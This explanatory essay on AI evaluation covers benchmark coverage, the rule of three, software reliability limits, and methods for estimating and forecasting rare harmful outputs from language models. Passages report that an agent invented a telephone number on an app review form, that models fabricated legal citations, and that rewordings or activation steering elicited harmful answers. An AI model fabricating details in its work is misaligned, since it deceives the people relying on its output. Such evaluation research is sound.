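Cohen classified the papers alone, and nobody checked whether a second reader would have agreed with him. He left out ten papers that he did not understand or that did not fit his categories. But he was lenient, and gave a paper credit for assessing performance if it measured at least one thing over a reasonably large sample of problems. A second reader might have changed some of the counts, but probably not enough to make assessments of coverage common.

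Cohen used "coverage" to mean the range of problems a technique can solve, which is close to generality. Several authors tried their programs on problems that looked different, such as a heart and a steam engine, without explaining how the problems differed or why they chose them. Cohen called coverage weak if a technique solves some of the types of problem in a defined space, and strong if it solves all of them. No paper showed strong coverage. One came close to attempting it by listing six basic operations that a knowledge-processing system should perform, but it tested only three. Cohen praised a paper on robotic assembly by Liu and Popplestone, even though it also used only three examples, because they had a mathematical model of the task and could choose examples that represented its range.

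### Theorems and demonstrations

Of the 149 papers that Cohen could sort by approach, 104 focused on formal models and algorithms, 37 on building complete systems, and only eight on both. He thought each approach lacked what the other could have supplied.

The theorists most often analyzed an algorithm by proving how slow it could be in the worst case. Cohen objected that such a proof doesn't show how often the bad cases occur or how the algorithm performs on average. Some of the theorists admitted this. One paper reported that its algorithm took exponential time in the worst case but often gave good results once the programmers had optimized it. Spielman and Teng's smoothed analysis later addressed this problem for linear programming, but in 1990 the usual way to find out how an algorithm typically performed was to try it on realistic problems. Only a third of the theoretical papers described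 repeated trials, and just four of them placed their technique inside a larger system.

The builders, by contrast, worked on realistic tasks, but 41% of their papers described only one illustrative example. Cohen complained that a demonstration doesn't explain why a system works, which conditions affect it, when it will fail or whether it can handle larger problems. He also argued that building a system doesn't test a hypothesis, because nobody had claimed the system couldn't exist.

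That last criticism is too sweeping, since one success is informative when experts doubt that a machine can do something. But most of the systems at AAAI-90 did nothing that experts had doubted a machine could do, and readers who wanted to use them needed to know where they would fail.

### Predicting where a method will fail

Cohen proposed that researchers combine the two approaches in a method he called MAD, for modelling, analysis and design. They would study the environment a system has to work in, model how its design and environment affect its behaviour, and use the model to predict what the system will do. They would then test the predictions, explain any that failed, and extend the model to similar systems. None of the 150 papers did all of this, but a few did enough to show its value.

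One of Cohen's examples was a method for solving scheduling problems, by Minton, Johnston, Philips and Laird. The method starts with a flawed schedule and repeatedly moves a job to the time that conflicts with the fewest other jobs. A move is a mistake if the program will have to change it again later. In a simplified model with only one correct schedule, the researchers showed that

P(mistake) ≤ (k − 1) × e^(−2(pc − d)²/c)

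where k is the number of times available for each job, c is the number of other jobs that constrain it, p is the chance that a wrong time conflicts with any one of those jobs, and d is the number of jobs now at the wrong time. The bound applies when pc is greater than d. Suppose there are 10 possible times, 100 constraining jobs and a 50% chance of conflict. With 30 jobs at the wrong time, the chance of a mistake is at most 0.3%. With 40, the formula gives a number above 1, which guarantees nothing. A user can therefore expect the method to repair a nearly correct schedule, and should be wary of using it on a very bad one.

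An explanation of why a program works can also help a researcher choose which unusual cases to test. Oren Etzioni thought the learning program PRODIGY/EBL did well because its problems had a non-recursive structure, meaning roughly that explaining a solution did not require the same kind of explanation again inside it. This gave him a reason to choose a particular case, so he needed only one, a version of the blocks world he built without that structure. The program performed worse on it, as he had predicted.

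Cohen answered five objections to his proposal. One was that AI systems are too complex to predict. He replied that designers can often manage with a rough model of one critical part, such as a bottleneck. Another was that predictable systems would be boring. He answered that a system can vary unpredictably within a predictable theme. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum had warned that using mathematics too early hides nature's surprises. Cohen replied that experimenters must expect something in order to be surprised, and that he knew of no field that formal models had held back.

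Cohen conceded more to the objection that theory tends to arrive late. A probabilistic account of the "certainty factors" in MYCIN, a medical program, appeared ten years after the program. Cohen hoped that developing models and systems together would shorten the delay. Ginsberg raised the last objection, that building systems was premature. He compared AI to medieval chemistry, saying that no attempt to turn lead into gold would succeed until someone invented nuclear physics. Cohen replied that the field aimed both to understand intelligence and to build intelligent systems, and that each kind of work could help the other.

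The objection about late theory has held up best. Nguyen observes that there is still no generally reliable way to predict when an input will be too unlike a neural network's training data for the network to handle. Developers came to rely on shared tests instead of the predictive models that Cohen wanted.

### What shared benchmarks changed

Calls for benchmarks were already growing in 1990. Cohen accepted that benchmarks would provide common criteria and might encourage researchers to find out why their systems did badly. But he thought AI lacked experiments mainly because it lacked hypotheses, and that benchmarks would produce more demonstrations without producing more hypotheses.

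Benchmarks did solve a problem that made many of the AAAI-90 papers hard to use. When every group chooses its own examples, a reader cannot tell whether a new method is better or was just tested on easier problems. A shared benchmark removes this doubt and, once built, lets other groups easily compare a new idea with earlier ones and build on whatever raises the score. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, cite the statistician David Donoho, who gives such shared targets much of the credit for fifty years of success in AI and machine learning.

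Researchers sometimes credit a real benchmark gain to the wrong cause. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, by Lipton and Steinhardt, describes a series of improvements in language modelling that researchers had attributed to new network designs. In 2018 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom showed that the improvements came from better tuning of the training settings. With equal tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. Shared benchmarks made the mistake easier to discover, because Melis and his colleagues could run the old design on the same tests as the new ones.

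A benchmark can also test less than its name suggests. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a study of a reading comprehension test based on news articles. The study found that a reader could answer 73% of the questions from a single sentence, while only 2% required several sentences. The rest were ambiguous or contained errors.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough comparison with Cohen's review. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these papers, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 17% chose at least some of their items by random sampling. Unlike in Cohen's review, two people reviewed each paper in a sample. Agreement was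 moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The review covers only papers that introduce benchmarks, a different population from Cohen's, so comparing the percentages does not show whether AI research as a whole has become more or less careful.

The way designers choose questions affects which unusual cases a test includes. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that borrows questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model can therefore score well without showing that it can solve the same problems with awkward numbers, and adding more AIME questions would not fix this.

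### What an average leaves out

AI researchers have not always judged systems by one average. In 1986 Giovanni Guida and Giancarlo Mauri proposed testing a language system on a random sample of sentences and on a second set that said the same thing in many different ways, to see whether the system coped with variation. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this broader approach lost ground because statistical methods were so successful in the 1990s. Researchers came to rely on the error rate over examples held back from training.

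Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that overall accuracy discourages people from looking for rare failures, because it gives every example the same weight. Suppose 1% of the images in a test contain people, and a classifier correctly labels half of those and 95% of the others. Fixing every error on images of people would raise its score by half a percentage point, while improving from 95% to 96% on the other images would raise it by almost a full point. A team that wants to rank first on the benchmark therefore gains more by improving on the ordinary images, even if mistakes about people are far more serious in the application.

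The average also weights all errors equally. Mistaking a cat for a dog counts as much as mistaking a person for an animal, and missing a stop sign counts the same whether or not a pedestrian is crossing. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend borrowing from software engineering, where testers write separate tests for particular ways a program might fail, rank the failures by severity and publish which tests the program passed.

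Their criticism applies less to some current practice than it did in 2021. For example, OpenAI's tests on selected conversations about suicide and self-harm are the kind they wanted. The average is also still the right measure when errors are about equally serious and the test resembles the intended use.

### Twenty-eight deployments

If benchmarks miss important failures, we would expect some systems to score well and then disappoint their users. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collected 28 such cases from education, healthcare, software engineering and law, and identified three ways this happens.

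One problem with evaluations is proxy displacement, in which evaluators measure something convenient instead of what matters. For example, code-writing systems that scored high for working code produced security vulnerabilities in nearly 40% of their solutions, and language models wrote fluent legal citations to authorities that did not exist.

In temporal collapse, evaluators treat immediate success as evidence of lasting ability. Students may finish more exercises with an AI assistant but remember less afterwards. To detect this, Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring what a person can do before using a system and again later, including without its help. A programming assistant could then score well on speeding up work but poorly on its effect on a junior programmer's skills.

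Distributional concealment occurs when a good average hides bad results for a particular group or setting. In one case, a healthcare system used patients' costs as a measure of their medical needs, and enrolled too few Black patients as a result. Substituting costs for needs was also an example of proxy displacement, and the two problems made each other worse.

These cases only partly support the view that research should pay more attention to unusual situations. Concealment involves small groups and unfamiliar settings, but the other two problems can affect ordinary users every day. A hospital system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. Comparing its alerts with what happened to the patients was enough to discover this, without a search for rare events.

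Mondal and Bhardwaj also chose cases where something had gone wrong, so the collection can't show how often a good benchmark score is misleading. The paper's argument is about generative AI, but several of the systems are old and some, such as the sepsis detector, are not generative. The cases do show that the three failures happen, and they give evaluators something specific to look for.

### Rare facts and missing occupations

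Researchers can test whether language model benchmarks neglect rare knowledge by counting how often a subject appears in documents or how many people look it up. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) reported that popular subjects dominated common question-answering datasets such as Natural Questions. It introduced PopQA, a dataset with subjects ranging from famous to obscure, to measure performance at each level of popularity.

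According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), designers of well-known tests such as MMLU took many questions from standardized exams and Wikipedia-based trivia. These sources, and therefore the tests, favour widely known facts and leave out most local history, indigenous botanical knowledge and niche technical specifications. Badhe and colleagues contrast GPT-4's reported 90th-percentile score on the American bar exam with such models' tendency to invent citations when asked about obscure or local jurisdictions. The exam tests general legal reasoning, but a lawyer may also need to find a little-known case.

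A test that accepts only one answer can also miss rare knowledge. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for facts on which sources disagree, searching web pages that AI developers' quality filters usually discard. For instance, one source gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and another gives August 27. After checking each answer against independent sources and having people review the results, they had 1,094 questions with at least two documented answers. They gave this test, ElephantBench, to 32 models without web access.

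On ElephantBench, the best model, Kimi K3, gave all the documented answers to 52% of the questions and only some of them to another 45%. It would have scored nearly 98% on a test that accepted any documented answer, and the test's designers might have concluded that there was nothing left to test. But an incomplete answer is not always a problem in practice. Someone who asks for a date of birth may want only the best-supported one, and a model can leave out a second date even if it has learned it.

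*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts a model has stored from facts it can recall when asked directly. Leading models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones but were much worse at recalling them. A benchmark limited to popular facts would miss this difficulty, and one that tests each rare fact with only one phrasing of the question could make it seem that the model hasn't stored the fact when it has.

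A fixed set of questions covers only what its designers thought to ask. To get around this, *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked models to state what they knew about subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia, and compared the statements with Wikipedia and up to 20 other web documents per subject. None of the 20 models produced more than 35% of the facts in the reference material, although up to 83% of a model's statements had support there. Most of the shortfall therefore came from what the models left out. The study measured what models volunteer, which can be much less than they know. The sample also excludes the most obscure subjects, because every subject needed a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters.

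Benchmarks also neglect some very common kinds of work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) with a US government database of occupations. The benchmarks contained 72,342 tasks but covered only 56.5% of the domains of work. Most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Only 1.4% of the tasks were in management and 0.3% in legal work, although workers in both fields do most of their work on computers. Wang and colleagues suspect that benchmarks concentrate on programming because its tasks are easy to state and the results are easy to check.

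A benchmark with more tasks can cover fewer domains. In the same study, GDPval covered 47.8% of the domains with 220 tasks, while WebShop covered 8.7% with 12,251 tasks about online shopping.

Coverage figures also depend on how researchers count. Wang and colleagues matched individual tasks to a list of 41 work activities and found that the agent benchmarks covered 85% of them. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigned 452 public benchmarks to work activities from the same database and found that they covered 24 of the 41, or 59%. Many tasks involve a general skill such as getting information, so researchers who count generously can quickly find coverage for most activities. Neither figure measures whether a benchmark includes the difficult or unusual situations within an activity.

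### Benchmarks can also understate ability

A low benchmark score can hide abilities, just as a high score can hide weaknesses. Kapoor and colleagues accept that benchmarks can overstate what AI systems can do. Developers can usually train a system to do well on any task specified precisely enough to score automatically, and test questions leak into training data. But an agent may fail a benchmark task because it meets a CAPTCHA, exceeds a request limit or gets stuck on a badly designed menu. Benchmarks also need many repetitions to produce an average, which makes it expensive to give each attempt the time and money it needs.

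Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend adding what they call open-world evaluations. In these, researchers give an agent one or a few long, realistic tasks, help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability they want to test, and study the record of what it did. For example, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini used Claude agents to write a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. That cost about $20,000, so nobody is likely to repeat it hundreds of times to calculate an average.

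In a first experiment, researchers asked an AI agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the program, sign it, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and get the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The experiment cost about $1,000. Only $25 went on development, and nearly all the rest was spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. A benchmark with a strict budget might have recorded this wasteful checking as a failure, even though the agent could do the job.

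The record also showed that the agent had invented a telephone number for the review form, which a simple pass mark would have hidden. Because the researchers read the record as well as checking the outcome, people who care most about what AI can do and people who care most about how it misbehaves both learned something from a single trial.

One success cannot show how often the agent would succeed, or whether another agent would do better. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that such experiments are hard to reproduce and that the agent's work is hard to separate from its helpers'. They recommend that experimenters state what they are trying to measure, do a trial run, monitor the agent as it works, and report every intervention, the full record and the cost. Such an evaluation may be enough for policymakers who want early warning of a new ability, but not for a company that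 plans to rely on the agent every day.

### Do benchmark rankings carry over to new data?

Researchers often need to know only which of two methods is better, and benchmarks may be good for this even when their scores are poor estimates of success in use. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) distinguish comparing methods from checking that a change has not made a system worse and from measuring a broad ability such as reasoning. They consider claims about broad abilities the most fragile, and stable rankings across many tests the only robust signal that leaderboards provide.

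According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a model's accuracy on ImageNet, a large benchmark for image classification, is a poor guide to its accuracy on other sets of images, but models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better elsewhere. Researchers who used ImageNet to choose between designs therefore usually chose the better one.

Two recent studies of other tasks support the same conclusion. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether AI models can predict what will happen when a company makes a change. It ranked 12 models on the benchmark and again on real changes, and the rank correlation was 0.92, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Both rankings had the same top five and bottom three models. The order in the middle changed more because the scores there were very close, and one model fell from second place to fifth.

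*SHELF* (2026) ranked 24 embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The rankings on its artificial library data were similar to those on two natural collections, though the rankings on the two natural collections were more similar to each other.

A popular leaderboard may be a poor substitute for a relevant test. *RehearsalBench* also used LMArena, which ranks models by public votes between their answers, to predict which model in each pair would do better on real changes. The LMArena ranking was right for 60% of the pairs, when guessing would get 50%. Ranking the models by price did slightly better, at 67%.

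A stable ranking also shows more when the new data differ more from the original data. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging a leaderboard by how well its order predicts the order on data from outside it. Its mildest test divides one benchmark at random, so both halves contain the same mix of tasks. An order that changes even on this test is a serious problem for the leaderboard, but an unchanged order shows little. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) takes a related precaution. Before comparing its ranking of models with an outside benchmark, it removes from its own data the tasks that correspond to that benchmark.

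A ranking of classifiers can carry over perfectly to new data and still be wrong about rare cases. Suppose again that 1% of images contain people. One classifier is right about 40% of those images and 96% of the others, while a second is right about 80% and 95%. The first scores 95.4% overall and the second 94.9%, and the first will score higher on every new collection that has the same mix and is large enough. But it fails on three times as many of the images that contain people, and the second scores higher overall once those images make up more than about 2.4% of the total.

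## How many tests would show that a failure is rare?

A test can include unusual situations and still be too small to show how rarely a system fails. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its uses, and a tester tries it n times. If the tests are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't change the chances in another, the system passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. A perfect run makes large values of p implausible, because a system that fails often would probably have failed during the test, but it doesn't show that p is zero.

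Statisticians usually set the limit at the failure rate for which a perfect run would be only 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

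After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. After a million, it is three in a million, which would still allow 3,000 failures a week in a service used a billion times a week. If the system fails once in the million tests, the limit rises to about 4.7 in a million. The true rate may be far below the limit in each case.

The 95% describes how the method performs over many tests. If the true failure rate is above the limit, the chance of a run with no failures is less than 5%. This does not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

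### A billion hours

To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running at once. Civil aircraft regulators set targets like this, and in 1993 two pairs of researchers separately showed that testing could not establish that a system meets them.

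In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours, so a tester with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the rate.

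Developers also fix the bugs that cause failures, and might hope to extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as its programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the flight target once the programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

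The wait is so long because testing finds the common bugs first. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. It also tracks the testing of a command and control system from its 40th failure to its 130th. Over that period, the average time between failures grew by a factor of 3.6, but the total testing time grew by a factor of almost 12.

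Another approach is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found many more shared failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so different teams tend to get the same ones wrong. Pan and colleagues report a similar problem with AI agents built on the same model, and warn against multiplying the agents' individual failure rates.

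A long test may not reveal this dependence. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably produce no joint failure. Engineers who concluded that the versions were independent would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

These results depend on how quickly a system can be tested. Butler and Finelli calculated that for a system that receives one input a day in use, running each test in a tenth of a second cuts the wait for a failure from over a million years to 1.3 years. They expected few real-time systems to benefit, since slower systems usually take longer over each input and someone also has to check the answers. Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, acknowledged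 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt was now whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers were correct. They also denied having proposed a fixed numerical limit for all systems, which some readers thought they had done.

### What earlier evidence adds

A Bayesian analysis starts with a set of beliefs about the failure rate, called a prior, and updates them with the test results to give the probability that the system will fail. In one version, Littlewood and Strigini treat all failure rates as equally likely at the start. After t hours without a failure, the chance of running another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only one chance in 1,001 of running for another million.

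An observer with a more favourable prior can reach a stronger conclusion, but mostly because of the prior. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone would have to believe before a perfect 1,000-hour test to conclude afterwards that the system had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer starts out believing that the chance is 46%, and the test raises that estimate to 50%.

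Good earlier evidence can still make a large difference to the limit. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that makes scans clearer. An older agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one has had such a reaction. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. If doctors first expect the two agents to be about equally risky, and give a 95% chance that the new one is at most five times as risky as the old, their limit after the 167 patients is 0.11%.

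Choosing a prior that represents ignorance doesn't avoid this kind of judgement, because statisticians have proposed several such priors. Winkler and colleagues found that they give very different answers when there are no failures in the data. For the contrast agent, the limits ranged from nearly zero to 1.8%.

Using the highest plausible rate isn't always cautious, either. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder came out at under 2% using the rule of three's upper limit for false alarms, but 5.3% using the average rate the authors expected from all their evidence. The higher false alarm rate made the disorder seem less likely, which could have led doctors to take it less seriously.

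For software, the earlier evidence is often a developer's record. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of n previous projects, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini add that even this assumes the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

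### When the bound misleads

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, that they match the conditions in which the system will be used, and that the tester recognises a failure when it happens. For example, a company that tests a chatbot in 1,000 conversations and finds no failures might use the rule to report an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate.

If the 1,000 conversations consist of ten questions, each in 100 wordings, and the chatbot treats all wordings of a question alike, the company has run only ten independent tests, and the limit is about 26%. If the conversations are independent but leave out a language that accounts for 2% of use, the chatbot could fail every time someone uses that language, and the overall limit would be about 2.3%. If the people checking the answers notice only one failure in ten, the limit is about 3%.

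More tests of the same kind don't solve the last two problems. A million conversations without the missing language would lower the reported limit to 0.0003%, but the chatbot might still be failing in 2% of its uses. Confidence in a test result also depends on confidence in the test's assumptions. A tester who thinks there is a 1% chance that the checking program is broken can't be 99.9% sure of a result that depends on it. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that costly analyses are often wrong when they claim that accidents are unlikely enough to permit operation.

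### Levesque's trillion numbers

A sample can also mislead about how severe the failures are. In *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), the AI researcher Hector Levesque imagines a trillion numbers whose average is 100,000. Most are tiny, but 1,000 of them are around 100 trillion. Someone who doesn't know this tries to estimate the average by drawing numbers at random.

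| Numbers drawn | Largest number so far | Average so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 934 | 100 |
| About 1,000 | 1 million | About 1,000 |
| About 1 million | 10 billion | About 10,000 |
| 1 billion | About 10 billion | About 10,000 |
| The whole collection | About 100 trillion | 100,000 |

Between the millionth draw and the billionth, the average settles at about 10,000, which is ten times too low. Even a billion draws have a 37% chance of missing all the enormous numbers, which make up one in a billion. By the rule of three, reducing that chance to 5% would take three billion draws.

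The example shows that an average can look stable for a very long time and still be badly wrong. A sample of any size can miss a rarer number that is big enough to dominate the average. But Levesque invented the numbers, so the example doesn't show that the harms from any actual system are distributed this way. Pan and colleagues think a similar distribution is common for AI agents, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic.

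A sampler who knows the largest possible number, M, can still calculate a limit on how much the unseen larger numbers add to the average. After n draws, the sampler can be 95% confident that numbers larger than any drawn make up at most 3/n of the collection, so they add at most 3M/n to the average. If M is 100 trillion, they could still add as much as 300,000 after a billion draws. The sampler who announced an average of 10,000 ignored this possibility.

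Levesque then supposes that each number is the number of deaths in one simulated year with a new technology, which is meant to solve a problem that kills 36,000 people a year. Most of the simulated years have fewer than 100 deaths, but one in a thousand has a million deaths, and one in a million ends in human extinction. An imagined opponent replies that a comet might hit the Earth too, and that we should ask what we really expect to happen instead of dwelling on incredibly rare events.

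Levesque grants that this is not unreasonable, since nobody can live by considering only the worst outcomes. He replies that we then have to decide how many of the results we can ignore, and the average at least counts them all. On the results so far, the technology's average is 10,000 deaths, against 36,000 expected from the problem. But if the next simulation produces 100 trillion deaths, the average rises to 100,000 and the technology looks worse than the problem.

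That last step depends on an impossible number of deaths, as Levesque partly admits. If no more than about eight billion people can die, the expected toll is roughly 9,000 a year, and the opponent is right that the technology does better on average. But about 8,000 of those deaths come from the one-in-a-million case, so the opponent has to count rare events even to reach this favourable estimate. Averaging this way also assumes that fewer deaths in other years could make up for human extinction, which many people would reject. We have to ignore some disasters, but we should choose which ones by their probability and harm together, not by rarity alone.

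### Searching for failures

A tester has to see some failures to measure a failure rate rather than just put an upper limit on it. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 to within 10% takes about ten million runs. That many runs would produce about 100 failures, a count that typically varies by about 10 through chance.

Testers can find failures much faster by looking for them, and often they only need to repeat the same request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, choosing the most likely token at each step, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for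 74% of the requests. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate with one answer but reached only 64% with 10,000, so testing one answer per request missed a difference between the models.

More elaborate searches change the input repeatedly, keeping the changes that bring the system closer to failure. These searches show that a failure is possible, which may be all a developer needs to know to fix it or to worry about an attacker. Like OpenAI's selected conversations about suicide, they don't show how often the failure happens in ordinary use. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by trying the wrong kind of input. Littlewood and Strigini similarly considered stress testing software more useful for debugging than for measuring reliability. An engineer can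 load a bridge with more than its normal weight and infer that it is safe under less, but software has no comparable scale of stress.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates how often a rare failure happens by making it more common and then correcting for the change. Suppose a language model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and an altered version gives the same answer once in ten. Each harmful answer from the altered version should count as a thousandth of a failure. If 500 answers from the altered version include 50 harmful ones, the estimate for the original model is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. A tester who sampled 500 answers from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of seeing any failure.

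In practice the correction differs from answer to answer. The estimate is the average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the altered model's answers, where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models, respectively, give answer x, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Testers can calculate p(x) and q(x) because a language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next.

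Angell and colleagues make the altered model by comparing the original's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then adding part of the difference to that activity as the model writes. To keep the two models similar, they can mix the models' predictions or switch back to the original after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. However, they checked the estimates against 10,000 directly sampled answers per request, which is too few to confirm estimates far below one in 10,000.

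They also found that the failure rate for one wording of a request may not predict the rate for another. Another AI system reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most dangerous rewording.

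The method works badly if the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the original produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose half of a model's failures are insults and half are dangerous instructions, and the altered version produces almost only insults. Most estimates will then be about half the true rate, and nothing in the results will reveal the error. Very occasionally the altered model will give dangerous instructions, and the huge correction for such an unlikely answer will make the estimate far too high. Angell and colleagues also note that their method needs access to the model's internal workings, relies on another AI system to recognise harmful answers, and estimates risks for a fixed list of requests rather than for everything users might ask.

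Several other papers from 2026 divide a rare failure into steps that are each less rare. If one run in ten reaches a first warning level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on, then six steps lead to a one-in-a-million failure. A tester can measure each step with a modest sample. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of such steps to estimate rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. *SCARCE* applies a related method to a population of users in which a chosen fraction are attackers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but repeatedly moves effort towards unfinished answers that seem to be heading for a failure. All of these methods need some measure of how close a run is to failing, so they would not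 work for a failure that comes without warning.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), by Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, borrows methods from statistical physics, where researchers have long studied events too rare to simulate directly. Its experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on children's stories, so they demonstrate the methods more than they measure dangerous behaviour.

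### Extrapolating from the worst results

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast failures from a test in which none had occurred. A query that produces a safe answer may still have had some chance of producing a harmful one, which they call its elicitation probability. If a tester measures this probability for every query in the test, the highest values may show how much higher the maximum would be in a larger set.

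An invented example shows how this works. Let p be the elicitation probability that a given share of queries reach or exceed.

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 1 in 9 million | 16 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 3,000 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1.8% | 4 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 14% | 2 |

In the measured rows, −ln p halves each time the queries become ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, the worst of 100,000 queries will produce a harmful answer about 14% of the time, even though a test of 1,000 queries produced none. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which turns this pattern into a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods, gives a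 reason to expect a straight line for many kinds of data, but not all.

To test the forecasts, they had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, they measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information.

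The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method gave too low a figure in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

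The team also tried a more ordinary setting, with 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They forecast the highest probability that an assistant would choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

These experiments covered deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so they didn't study what happens when users change their behaviour. A line fitted to ten points can also shift a good deal depending on which test queries are chosen.

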